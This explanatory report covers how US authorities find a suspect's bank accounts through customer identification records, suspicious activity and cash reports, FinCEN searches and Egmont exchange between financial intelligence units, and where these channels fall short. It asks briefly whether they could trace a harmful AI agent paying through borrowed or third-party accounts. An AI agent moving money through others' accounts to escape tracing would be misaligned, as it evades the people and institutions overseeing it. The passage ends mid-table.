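# How governments find every account tied to a wrongdoer, and whether the same channels could map the accounts of a harmful AI agent

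## What it takes to find all of someone's accounts

Investigators trace a suspect's accounts to follow stolen money, establish who profited from a crime and seize what remains. No authority in the United States holds a list of who banks where. Each bank, credit union, broker and payment company keeps records of its own customers, so an investigator who wants to find every account one person controls has to combine records from many of them.

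Much of this work goes through the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN is the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives reports of suspicious finance, analyses them and passes the results to investigators. An FIU holds reports rather than a directory of accounts. US institutions report suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000, among other things, so an account used only for a salary and ordinary card payments may never appear in FinCEN's database.

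### What a bank records when it opens an account

The duty to identify customers comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a set of US laws from 1970 that make financial institutions keep records and file reports. The details are in a 2003 regulation, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. For a US person, the identification number is a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number. A foreigner may instead give the number of a passport, an alien identification card or another government document with a photograph.

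The bank then has a "reasonable time" after opening the account to verify what it collected. It can check a driver's licence or passport, or compare the customer's answers with records from a credit bureau or public database. It must form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, but it doesn't have to be certain. It must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, so investigators can still look for recently closed accounts.

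Each of these details can serve as an identifier, which links records to a particular person or company, but some are more useful than others. Thousands of people may share a name, and a household shares an address, but a taxpayer number should belong to only one person. Foreign customers are harder to match because the rule lets the same person give a passport number to one bank and a taxpayer number to another. The two records then have only a name, a birth date and perhaps an address in common.

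Mondaq's *FinCEN And Banking Agencies Allow Banks To Collect Customers' SSNs* describes a June 2025 order that lets many banks get a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer, which suits online account opening. The change probably matters little when searching for someone's accounts, since the number ends up in the bank's records either way.

The bank also assigns an account number, which identifies the account within that bank and is unrelated to the customer's account numbers elsewhere. The identification rule does not mention the phone, computer or internet address that someone used to apply. Banks that open accounts online commonly log these details to catch fraud, and a log showing that one device opened six accounts under six names is a strong hint of a single user. But because the rule does not require these logs, an investigator cannot count on every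 institution having them or keeping them as long as the customer's name.

Company customers need a further step. The company's own name and number say little about who is behind it, and for a long time banks did not have to ask. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) introduced the duty to do so, on the ground that the gap let criminals use the financial system anonymously. Banks must now identify each company's beneficial owners. In ordinary use a beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or account; the legal test, in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, has two parts:

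- every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company's equity;
- one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, such as a chief executive.

According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the federal bank examiners' manual, this means between one and five people per company. The rule doesn't cover certain customers, including listed companies and regulated financial firms, or accounts that a company opened before the rule began to apply.

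Banks used to have to identify a company's owners again whenever it opened another account, but FinCEN lifted that requirement in February 2026. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026), a bank now has to identify the owners when the company opens its first account there, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures require it. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed writing this change into the rule itself, with comments due by January 19, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). The change reduces paperwork, but it also means a company can change hands and open a new account while the bank's file still names the old owner, which could mislead someone searching later.

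Regulators are also still extending the identification rules to new kinds of institution. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (June 2026), proposed jointly with the banking regulators, would apply them to licensed issuers of stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.

### Why the records are scattered

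The identification rule requires the bank to record and keep all this information, but does not require it to send a copy to the government.

An ordinary deposit account could be at any of roughly 8,500 institutions. FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer, counted 4,238 insured commercial banks and savings institutions in the second quarter of 2026. NCUA's *Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary* (2026), from the regulator of credit unions, lists 4,250 federally insured credit unions, with 145.8 million members, at the end of March. These figures exclude brokers, money transmitters and other financial institutions. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* gives the widest count, about 335,000 registered institutions and other filers that submit reports under the BSA.

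A list of someone's accounts begins to go out of date as soon as an investigator has it, because people keep opening new ones. The president of the American Bankers Association, quoted in ABA Banking Journal, estimates that US banks open between 140 and 160 million accounts a year.

### Finding accounts, obtaining records, freezing money

"Tracing the money" involves three tasks with different legal requirements. The first is to find out which institutions hold accounts for the target. The second is to obtain the account records, such as statements, application forms and copies of identity documents. The third is to freeze the money so that nobody can move it.

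Learning which bank holds an account does not give investigators the account's records. FinCEN (2025), in a fact sheet on its search programme, stresses that a match reported by a bank is only lead information, which tells investigators where to look but is not itself evidence or a bank record. To get the documents, investigators still need a subpoena or another legal instrument, and must meet whatever standard the law sets for it.

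Freezing is a separate process that need not wait for the other two. When a fraud victim reports a transfer quickly, the victim's bank already knows where the payment went, so the authorities can try to stop it without knowing what else the thief owns. FinCEN does this through its Rapid Response Program. It passes information to FIUs abroad and encourages foreign authorities to freeze the funds under their own laws. FinCEN reports that victims' cases in the programme came to more than $362.6 million in the 2025 fiscal year, of which partners froze $182.2 million, about half. Even a high share would not show how well anyone can map a thief's accounts.

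This section mainly covers finding the accounts and the start of the second task. The two are hard to separate in practice because the first bank statements investigators obtain usually contain the names for their next search.

### How to judge a search

Suppose a target has 10 accounts and a search reports 8 matches. Six belong to the target, and the other two belong to strangers with the same name.

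Completeness is the share of all accounts a target controls that a search finds:

completeness = correct matches ÷ all the target's accounts = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

Precision is the share of reported matches that really belong to the target:

precision = correct matches ÷ all reported matches = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

An investigator can usually gain completeness by giving up some precision, or the reverse. A search that ignores dates of birth and accepts any similar name might return 20 matches, of which 8 are correct. If the person has 10 accounts, completeness rises to 80% and precision falls to 40%. A missed account leaves money under the wrongdoer's control, while a false match draws a stranger's finances into a criminal investigation.

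Precision is much easier to measure than completeness, since investigators can check each match against the bank's records. Measuring completeness requires knowing the total number of accounts, 10 in the example, which nobody knows in a real case. FinCEN counts the positive responses to its searches each year, but its annual review doesn't give the number of false matches or missed accounts. Completeness also doesn't reflect how much money each account holds, so the four missing accounts could be empty or hold nearly all the money.

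Speed also needs two measures. The first is how long investigators take to get an initial list of institutions, which need only include some of the places where the target banks. The second is how long they take to complete the whole search, including a final round that finds nothing new.

The two measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, the first list arrives on day 14 and names three banks. Prosecutors subpoena the banks' records, which arrive on day 40 and show regular transfers to a small company. A second search, this time on the company, finds two more banks on day 60. A third, finished on day 80, finds no more. The search took 14 days by the first measure and 80 by the second. Waiting for records took 26 of the 66 extra days, and the two further searches took the other 40.

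When investigators find nothing new in a round of searching, they have run out of leads, but they may still have missed many accounts. An account under an unfamiliar name that never exchanges money with the known accounts could go undetected through any number of rounds.

### Why a search by name misses accounts

A company's account is held under the company's name and identification number. If the target is behind the company, the bank's ownership record may name them, but it can omit them in several ways. If five partners own 20% each, all of them fall below the 25% ownership threshold, so the bank has to record only the one person who manages the business. If a trust owns 25% or more, the rule treats the trustee as the owner, and the bank doesn't have to record the people who benefit from the trust.

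A more basic weakness is that the information comes from the customer. Under eCFR's text of the rule, a bank may rely on what a company states about its owners unless it knows of facts that reasonably call the statement into question. The bank does verify identity, but National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) notes that FinCEN distinguishes verifying who a person is from establishing that the person owns or controls the company. Someone with a genuine passport can therefore sign as the owner of a business that another person runs, and the bank can have the wrong name on file even after following the procedure correctly. Where governments keep company ownership registers, the name can also be checked there.

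The same problem arises without a company. A third-party account is an account in one person's name that someone else uses, with or without the holder's knowledge. A cousin may lend an account, a stranger may sell the login to one, or a thief may take over an existing account or open a new one with a stolen identity.

If someone opens an account as another person's agent, the FFIEC manual treats that other person as the customer, and the bank must collect that person's details. But this depends on the agent disclosing the arrangement. If the applicant claims the account as their own and later hands over the password, the bank has four accurate identifiers for the applicant, none of which leads to the real user.

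A perfect search for the target's name across every institution in the country could still find only a small share of their accounts. Investigators find the rest mostly through how people use them, such as payments to and from known accounts, a shared address, or a device used to log in under several names. Nearly all of this evidence is in records that investigators can get only after they know which institution to approach.

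### The four channels

US investigators combine four channels to get around these limits. The oldest is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank files confidentially with FinCEN when it suspects that a customer or transaction is involved in crime. Investigators later search FinCEN's database of these reports. The second is the Egmont Group, an association of 182 national financial intelligence units (FIUs), through which one country's FIU can ask another for information about a subject. The other two channels are named after sections of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Under section 314(a), a law enforcement agency or FinCEN itself starts a request, and the institutions that receive it must search their records for the named subjects and report any matches. Under section 314(b), one registered institution can ask another for information, and the second is protected from liability if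 it answers but doesn't have to.

All four channels were developed for human suspects. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, might pay from accounts in the name of its operator (the person or organisation that runs it), a company or a stranger. If such an agent did harm, how many of those accounts could governments find through the four channels, and how soon?

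## Reports that banks file on their own suspicion, from 1970

The oldest of the four channels began in 1970, when Congress passed the BSA to give investigators reports of large cash transactions. Congress let the Treasury choose the threshold, which has been $10,000 since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

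Someone with $25,000 in notes could avoid a fixed reporting threshold by depositing the money at three branches, so in 1987 the Treasury made banks add up the cash that one person moves in a day. Splitting transactions to avoid the report, known as structuring, is also illegal in itself. But cash reports don't cover fraud by cheque or wire transfer, and in 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require reports of suspected crime of any kind. Banks had been reporting their suspicions to regulators and police on several forms. In 1996 a single form, the SAR, replaced them, and banks had to send it only to FinCEN.

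FinCEN keeps the suspicion reports (SARs) and the cash reports (currency transaction reports, or CTRs) in one database that investigators can search. By FinCEN's count, institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million CTRs. SAR filings have grown every year since 2022, when there were 4.3 million.

### From alert to filing

A hypothetical small company's account normally receives a few invoice payments a month. One week, 11 strangers pay the company $40,000 in total, and it sends nearly all the money on to a crypto exchange. The bank's monitoring software compares the payments with the account's history and raises an alert. An employee then reviews the company's file, the payers and any earlier alerts, and may ask the company what the money was for.

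A bank must file a SAR when transactions total at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal activity, aim to evade the BSA's reporting rules, or have no lawful purpose that the bank can find. For money transmitters, the threshold is generally $2,000. Under the "reason to suspect" standard, a bank can break the rule by overlooking something it should have noticed.

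If the employee finds an ordinary explanation, the bank files no report. It doesn't have to write down why, as FinCEN (2025) confirmed that October in answers issued with the banking regulators. An investigator who later searches the database will find no sign that anyone looked at the account.

If the bank decides to file, it generally has 30 calendar days from the date it first detected facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect on that date, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days even if it finds none. Under the federal examiners' manual, this period starts when the bank has looked into the software's alert and knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is reportable, not when the alert appears. Banks are supposed to review alerts promptly, but if the software flags the company's payments after 10 days and the employee needs another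 25 to reach a view, the bank can file on day 65 and still be on time, or on day 95 if it has no suspect.

Later reports on the same customer can take longer. Under optional FinCEN guidance, a bank that detects suspicious activity on day 0 files its first SAR on day 30, watches for another 90 days and files a follow-up on day 150. If the company starts paying into a previously unseen account on day 31, FinCEN might not receive that account's details until 119 days later.

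When a violation needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still under way, the SAR regulation requires the bank to telephone a law enforcement agency at once and then file the report. The call can let an investigator start examining an account on the day the bank spots the violation. But the bank has to recognise the emergency, and the call adds nothing to the database.

Filing doesn't stop the payment either. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and more than 100 other news organisations published the FinCEN Files, which drew on a large leak of SARs. Experts told BuzzFeed News reporters that a loophole lets a bank process a transaction it has flagged as suspicious and still earn its fee. This helps someone tracing accounts, because an account that stays open keeps producing records of where the money went, but it also lets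 the suspicious money move.

### What a report contains

A bank must not tell its customer that it has filed a SAR, or disclose anything that would show that one exists. In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued a joint statement on what banks may and may not disclose. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, a bank may discuss the underlying facts, for example by asking where funds came from or telling a customer that it has restricted an account because of suspected fraud. A careful criminal could guess from such a conversation that the bank has filed a SAR and start moving money, so the secrecy only partly protects a later search.

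The form has separate fields for each subject's name, address, date of birth, identification number, phone and email, and for affected account numbers and internet addresses. The bank also explains what happened in a free-text narrative. The account-number field mostly covers accounts at the filing bank. Accounts elsewhere appear in the narrative, as the source or destination of payments, if the writer thought to include them. In the example, the SAR would give the company's account number and its manager's name, and might also name the crypto exchange and the banks that the 11 strangers used.

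The narrative is also the part that filers most dislike writing. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade body, calls it extremely time-consuming and a major burden, and recommends templates for routine kinds of crime. Templates might well make the reports more consistent, but they might also discourage filers from including the stray detail, such as a second company at the same address, that leads to another account.

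A SAR can also shorten the step after the search. Regulations require the bank to keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to FinCEN or a law enforcement agency on request. So an investigator who finds a SAR can often see the first statements without waiting for a subpoena, although prosecutors usually still need one to get records they can use in court.

### What cash reports add

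A CTR depends only on the amount of cash, not on suspicion, so the two kinds of report miss different activity. A customer who seems entirely respectable can generate years of CTRs, each giving the name, address and taxpayer number of the person involved, and usually an account.

Investigators value these details. GAO surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database, and 60% replied. It estimated that about 75% considered unique account information a very important aspect of CTRs and that 94% used the account-number field at least occasionally. In one money laundering case, CTRs helped investigators find more bank accounts connected with the scheme.

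CTRs can also help with third-party accounts. A bank must identify both the person who brings in the cash and the person or business they act for. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told GAO that a CTR may name someone who handled cash for a business when the bank's records do not. A man who owns nothing on paper but deposits cash for three restaurants would appear on the reports for all three.

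The reports are sometimes too detailed. A bank may have to combine the cash deposits of many people into one report, and one large bank described CTRs with more than 750 parties. Of the CTRs filed since 2014, law enforcement agencies opened 2.3% in the 2023 fiscal year, but they opened 52.4% of those with more than 50 parties. The long reports are probably no more useful than the others. They contain more names, so they match more searches, and some officials complained to GAO that they produce false positives.

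Banks may also exempt some customers, mainly other banks, government bodies and certain established businesses. The Treasury has tightened the rule in parts of the southwest border region, where money services businesses must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 under an order that, according to Morrison Foerster, runs through March 1, 2027. These rules don't cover payments made without cash. Software can't handle banknotes, so CTRs would help find an AI agent's accounts only where a person had deposited or withdrawn cash.

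### How investigators search the database

An authorized investigator logs in to a FinCEN tool called BSA Search and enters known details about the subject, such as a name, date of birth, taxpayer number or address. Most agencies search every kind of BSA report at once. For a larger case, the investigator can import a list of names and numbers and download up to 5,000 reports in a session. If a report contains a new account number or associate, the investigator searches for that next.

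This is much faster than writing to banks because the reports are already in the database. Within the first hour of a case, the investigator can have the names of several institutions and know where to send subpoenas. The search can also find accounts that closed many years ago.

FinCEN counted over 63.9 million searches of the reports in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 2.52 million went through BSA Search, which 464 agencies can use. The other 61.38 million came from a few federal agencies that load the reports into their own systems and search them alongside other data. The total is a poor measure of the number of suspects, since one investigator may run dozens of searches on a single person. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) gives a better measure of scale, reporting that agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31% from 2014.

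Over 85% of federal law enforcement agencies could search the database directly, but only 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones could, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, which covered the 2020 audit. Agencies without direct access can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to run a search. GAO estimated that few local agencies did so, and found that some may not have known the reports existed.

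FinCEN also looks for patterns across many reports. In September 2026 it published an analysis of investment scams run from overseas compounds. The analysis identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity in 33,904 BSA reports, according to Morrison Foerster. Such analysis can connect victims and accounts that no single bank would link. But the reports dated from September 2023 to December 2025, so the newest were eight months old by publication. Investigators may have seen individual reports much sooner.

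### Why 88.6% is not a completeness rate

FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the criminal cases IRS investigators opened in the 2025 fiscal year had at least one BSA filing associated with the primary subject. This percentage counts people with any filing, so it doesn't measure what share of a suspect's accounts the filings reveal.

Suppose 100 suspects have 10 accounts each, and 89 of the suspects appear in the database. If each of the 89 has one report covering one account, the database reveals 89 of the 1,000 accounts, or 8.9%. If the reports cover all 10 accounts of each of the 89, it reveals 890, or 89%. The published figure is consistent with both cases and anything in between, because it counts a subject with a CTR from a used-car purchase in 2016 the same as one with 40 SARs from a dozen banks.

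The cases are also a selected group. IRS criminal investigators deal with tax crime and money laundering, which often involve suspicious payments and heavy use of cash. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, they investigated 1,394 cases of refund fraud from 2023 to 2025, and 99% had a filing on the primary subject. The figures are much lower for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which has a wider mix of cases. In 2025, SARs or CTRs were linked to 38.8% of its active complex financial crime investigations and 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations. The two agencies don't measure quite the same thing, but a gap this wide suggests that the share of cases with a filing depends heavily on the kind of crime.

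Cases that began with a report are bound to have one, but they have little effect on the percentage. Only 11.7% of the IRS cases originated from a BSA filing, and if all of those had a filing on the primary subject, then about 87% of the remaining cases did too. The timing of the reports is a bigger worry. Only reports that were in the database before the investigation began can help to find an account, and the percentage doesn't separate these from later ones. A bank that receives a subpoena, for example, may review its customer and file a SAR as a result.

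So the figure supports the more modest conclusion that a search of the database will usually give investigators something to start with when they are looking into a suspect in financial crime. FinCEN's survey of users also supports this, since 91% of respondents said the data had revealed information they did not have before. But only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that low response may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of 2% to 10% in the surveys from 2018 to 2022, and noted that the people who reply may not represent those who don't.

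### Unread reports and unwatched accounts

Investigators never open most of the reports. GAO found that institutions filed more than 167 million CTRs from 2014 to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in that time. Agencies had accessed only 7.6% of the reports filed in 2014 through the portal, though those had been available the longest.

These numbers could overstate or understate how much the reports are used. Someone who downloads 5,000 reports in a batch may read none of them, yet all 5,000 count as accessed. An investigator can also read the main details on the results screen without opening the report, and the 5.4% leaves out agencies that search copies in their own systems. When GAO added the available data from those systems for 2023, the share that agencies accessed that year was still under 3%.

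The audit covered CTRs. SARs presumably do better, since each one records a suspicion, but how much better is unclear. Sources for the FinCEN Files told BuzzFeed News that most SARs are never read, though this was an informed opinion rather than a count.

Unread SARs can still help investigators find accounts, because a search for a name can turn up a report that has sat unopened for six years. A low reading rate is a more serious failure if the aim is to catch a criminal whom nobody is looking for yet, because someone has to read the report before there is a name to search.

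According to Money Laundering News, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires the Justice Department to supply data on how long law enforcement takes to act after a SAR is filed, and on how often reports contain information that leads to action. The data are poor so far. In a 2022 audit, GAO found that the department's first annual report left out two agencies that track some of their use of BSA reports. The department later hoped to improve its figures through a database run by its organised crime task forces, but the task forces' central office closed in 2025.

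A worse gap arises when the bank never notices the activity. On October 10, 2024, FinCEN penalised TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States. The penalty made up nearly all of the more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties FinCEN imposed that fiscal year. TD pleaded guilty to criminal charges the same day. According to the Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. These transactions included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that handles payroll and most direct debits.

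TD's staff could still report what they noticed themselves, and the bank still filed many SARs. But for six years, a criminal who moved money through TD by ordinary bank transfer was unlikely to set off an alert. An investigator who searched the database for such a criminal would have found no SAR, just as for an honest customer. The ten largest filers submitted about 48% of all SARs in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023*, so a failure at one big bank can remove a large part of the country's coverage without anyone outside the bank noticing.

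TD is an extreme case, but smaller lapses are common. GAO found that each year from 2015 to 2018, examiners cited BSA violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised. Only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's whole compliance programme, and many of the rest presumably did not affect whether anyone could find an account.

### The argument over how much to report

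Banks complain that the system pushes them to protect themselves by reporting activity they don't find very suspicious, which they call "defensive filing". A bank may pay a large penalty for failing to report a money launderer, but it loses only staff time by filing an unnecessary SAR. Filers also seldom learn whether a report was useful. America's Credit Unions says that compliance staff would do more good on higher-value investigations, and claims that banks of all sizes agree.

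GAO examined 11 banks and credit unions and estimated that each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the BSA in 2018. Reporting suspicious and other activity made up 28% of the total on average. Compliance costs were proportionally higher for the smaller institutions.

Investigators reply that nobody can tell in advance which report will matter. FinCEN estimated that if the government had doubled both thresholds, banks would have filed 65% fewer CTRs and 21% fewer SARs in 2018. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that losing those reports would harm their investigations, but their answers to GAO's 2024 survey weaken this claim somewhat for CTRs. GAO estimated that 90% could have used SARs in place of CTRs, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. Only 25% considered 314(a) requests a similarly efficient substitute.

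Which side is right depends on the purpose. A mass of weak reports may bury the strong ones when the government is looking for unknown criminals, but it does little harm when the government is looking for the accounts of someone already under investigation. The weak reports even help there, because each one ties a name to an account. Together the reports form a partial account directory that banks pay for and nobody set out to build, though asking for millions of written suspicions would be an odd way to create one deliberately.

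Since 2025 the government has mostly sided with the banks. In October 2025 FinCEN told them that a cash transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself call for a SAR, and that after filing one they need not separately review whether the activity has continued. FinCEN said it was restating existing law, but many banks had treated the 90-day follow-up as compulsory, so some will probably drop it. This should prevent few first reports, since a follow-up concerns a customer the bank has already reported, but it could delay the discovery of new accounts to which that customer sends money.

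FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on compliance programmes goes further. According to National Law Review, a bank would comply if it set up a suitable programme and carried it out "in all material respects", and would direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. Bank regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action over a bank's programme. FinCEN acknowledges in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

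This seems a sensible way to spend a fixed budget, but it makes some accounts harder to find. A third-party account often belongs to an ordinary person with a salary and a clean history, and criminals choose such people partly for that reason. A bank that watches its low-risk customers less closely will file fewer reports on these accounts. Better monitoring of risky customers could make up for the lost reports overall, but probably not when the target relies on borrowed names.

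The proposal would not change the SAR or CTR forms or thresholds. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* lists those changes among the reforms still to come. Comments closed on June 9. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, published a matching proposal on July 7. Morrison Foerster's survey of October 26 still describes all the rules as proposed. Since the final rules would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues them, banks have until at least late 2027 to comply.

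The measures that the government has completed since late 2025 mostly narrow what it collects:

- On December 31, 2025, FinCEN finalised a two-year delay in the duty of certain investment advisers to file SARs. Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026) gives the new date as January 1, 2028.
- In August 2026 it permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster. Investigators have to rely more heavily on the ownership details in bank files.
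- On November 6, 2026, it withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments and to extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, as reported by Keely (2026), in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

One change in the customer due diligence proposal of November 2026 goes in the other direction: it would specify the information that a bank must obtain about each beneficial owner (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). If every bank had to record the same identifiers, investigators could more easily match one owner across several companies, including in SARs that name the owner as a subject.

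## Exchange between national financial intelligence units, from 1995

FinCEN's database mainly covers activity at institutions in the United States. It may show that a suspect wired $80,000 to a bank in Singapore, but not how many other accounts he has there. US citizens and residents must declare their foreign accounts once these hold more than $10,000 in total, and FinCEN received 1.8 million such declarations in the 2025 fiscal year. Someone hiding stolen money is unlikely to file one. To find undeclared accounts, investigators depend on foreign authorities, and asking the other country's FIU is often quickest.

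The formal alternative is mutual legal assistance, in which one country's prosecutors or courts ask another's to gather evidence, usually under a treaty. This produces records that prosecutors can use at trial, but stolen money can cross several borders before the first request has been translated. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a guide for FIUs by the Egmont Group, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering), INTERPOL and the United Nations crime office (UNODC), says that mutual legal assistance can be slow and isn't always effective.

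In 1995, 13 FIUs met at the Egmont Palace in Brussels and set up an informal network, the Egmont Group, to share intelligence directly. In 1997 the group launched the Egmont Secure Web, an encrypted system for messages between members. Members adopted a charter in 2007, which the group revised in November 2025 (Egmont Group, 2025), and it sets out their obligations. The group is still growing, and its *Annual Report 2024–2025* lists five new members in the latest year.

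The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) sets binding rules for exchanging information, but the group has no court to enforce them. When it reviewed two formal complaints in 2024–25, it concluded that the FIUs involved were breaking some of its requirements, and its next step was to draft action plans for them.

### How a request travels

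Suppose the FBI is investigating a man in Ohio for fraud, and his bank statements show three transfers to a company's account in Singapore. The FBI asks FinCEN for help, and FinCEN prepares a request to Singapore's FIU.

The joint guide advises an FIU to assess whether the answer is likely to help its case before sending a request, since not every report with a foreign element justifies one. FinCEN then has to describe the case, explain the link with Singapore and give its reason for asking. It should also say, as far as it can, how it will use the reply. The sample form in the Egmont Group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2017) has fields for the subject's name, aliases, date of birth, passport number, phone numbers, known bank accounts and related businesses. An AI agent has no passport or date of birth, so a request about one would have to name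 its operator, or the people and companies whose accounts it uses.

The need to show a link with the receiving country limits the search more than anything else on the form. Under the principles, an FIU that writes to several others at once must explain what connects the case to those countries. It should not use a large distribution list unless the link holds for every recipient. Under the joint guide, FIUs should also avoid "fishing expeditions". So FinCEN can't simply ask the other 181 members whether the man from Ohio has an account in their country. It first needs some sign of a link to each country, such as a payment, a trip or a company registration.

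Without this rule, small FIUs would spend their time answering questions about strangers, and the names of suspects, some of them innocent, would circulate around the world. But the rule also keeps FIUs from finding accounts in countries with no known connection to the suspect, however quickly they answer each other.

FinCEN sends the request over the Egmont Secure Web, which the 2017 guidance recommends FIUs check daily. Singapore's FIU should acknowledge the request and name the analyst responsible. The analyst searches the FIU's own records, and any others the law allows, and sends back the results. The guidance also suggests that FIUs watch for new information about the subjects of old requests, so they can pass it to the FIU that asked. If Singapore's FIU does this, FinCEN might hear about an account the man opens a year later.

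### What the receiving FIU can search

Suppose a suspect has four accounts at three banks in one country, and only one bank has ever reported him, over a single account. If the country's FIU can search only the reports it already holds, it will find one of the four accounts, a completeness of 25%. If no bank had reported him, the FIU would reply that it has no trace of him. That reply would be accurate, but the FIU that asked could easily misread it as evidence that he has no accounts there.

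An FIU with the power to question banks can also ask the bank that filed the report about the man's other accounts, and ask the same of banks that have never reported him. It still has to choose which banks to ask, unless the country has a central register showing where he holds accounts.

Under the principles, FIUs should be able to obtain additional information from banks and make domestic inquiries on behalf of a foreign FIU. They should then share everything they could have obtained for a case of their own. Some national laws, however, let an FIU question a bank only after it has received a suspicion report, so a foreign request alone is not enough.

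This problem appears in the Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025), posted in January 2026. It draws together evaluations of 23 jurisdictions in and around Europe by FATF and MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's equivalent. The evaluators' recommendations for countries with middling marks included letting the FIU obtain information from financial firms without a prior report.

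FIUs also differ in what they can look up without asking a bank. For the European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019), officials asked FIUs in the European Union (EU) about 73 sources of information, including those held by other public authorities. Of the 24 that replied, some had direct access to more than 30 of the sources and others to fewer than five. The type of organisation may explain part of the difference, since an FIU inside a police force can presumably reach criminal records more easily than one inside a finance ministry. Of 139 FIUs that answered an Egmont survey in 2025, 102 were administrative bodies, 18 were law enforcement agencies, and the rest were judicial or mixed units.

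Asking banks takes longer than relying on old reports, and it tells more people about the investigation. A bank that learns of a foreign inquiry might close the customer's account, which would warn him. The 2017 guidance therefore encourages the receiving FIU to discuss the matter with the asking FIU before approaching anyone outside government. An investigator may have to choose between a quick, discreet reply and a fuller one that arrives later.

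### What the asking FIU may do with the reply

Suppose Singapore's FIU finds two more accounts. FinCEN may use this information only for the purpose it gave in the request. FinCEN needs the Singapore FIU's consent before passing the information to another agency or using it in court.

Since 2022 the principles have made this easier. Unless the supplying FIU explicitly refuses, the asking FIU may assume that it can share the reply with the authorities named in the request. If FinCEN named the FBI, FinCEN can pass it the account details at once. If the FBI later wants to bring in tax investigators, FinCEN has to ask the supplying FIU for permission. Even in San Marino, the only one of the 23 jurisdictions to get top marks for international cooperation, evaluators found that the need for foreign consent delayed domestic investigations.

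The principles also cover databases that several agencies share. If other authorities can search an FIU's data directly, the FIU must store foreign information so that they can access it only as far as the FIU that supplied it has consented. A detective investigating a man might therefore not learn that a colleague elsewhere in the country has already found the man's accounts abroad.

An FIU must not refuse a request because the case also involves tax, or because its country's banks owe their customers secrecy. It may refuse if the asking FIU can't protect the information, has given nothing in return or has a record of poor cooperation. It has to justify any refusal.

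A reply that names two accounts is only a lead. To get the bank statements as evidence, prosecutors will usually still need mutual legal assistance, though they can now name the bank and both accounts in their request.

### Disclosures that nobody requested

FIUs also send each other information without being asked, and these disclosures need no reply. In 2024 Egmont members sent each other 22,625 requests, and sent 106,736 unprompted disclosures to FIUs and other authorities abroad. Neither figure shows how many people the exchanges concerned, since a single request can cover one subject or more than 50.

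Unprompted disclosures can reveal accounts an investigator had no reason to ask about. Suppose a bank in Malta becomes suspicious of the Ohio man's account and reports it to Malta's FIU. If an analyst there notices the American address and forwards the details, FinCEN learns of an account in a country it had no grounds to contact.

But this depends on a foreign bank becoming suspicious and a foreign official deciding to share the report. EU law requires FIUs to pass on reports that concern another member state, but the Commission found that few complied. In 2018, 16 member states sent fewer than 100 disclosures each through the EU's exchange system, and six sent none. Egmont's analysis of the 23 evaluations found that making few unprompted disclosures was a recurring weakness, even in countries with good marks.

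### FinCEN's traffic in fiscal 2025

FinCEN received roughly twice as much as it sent:

| | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|
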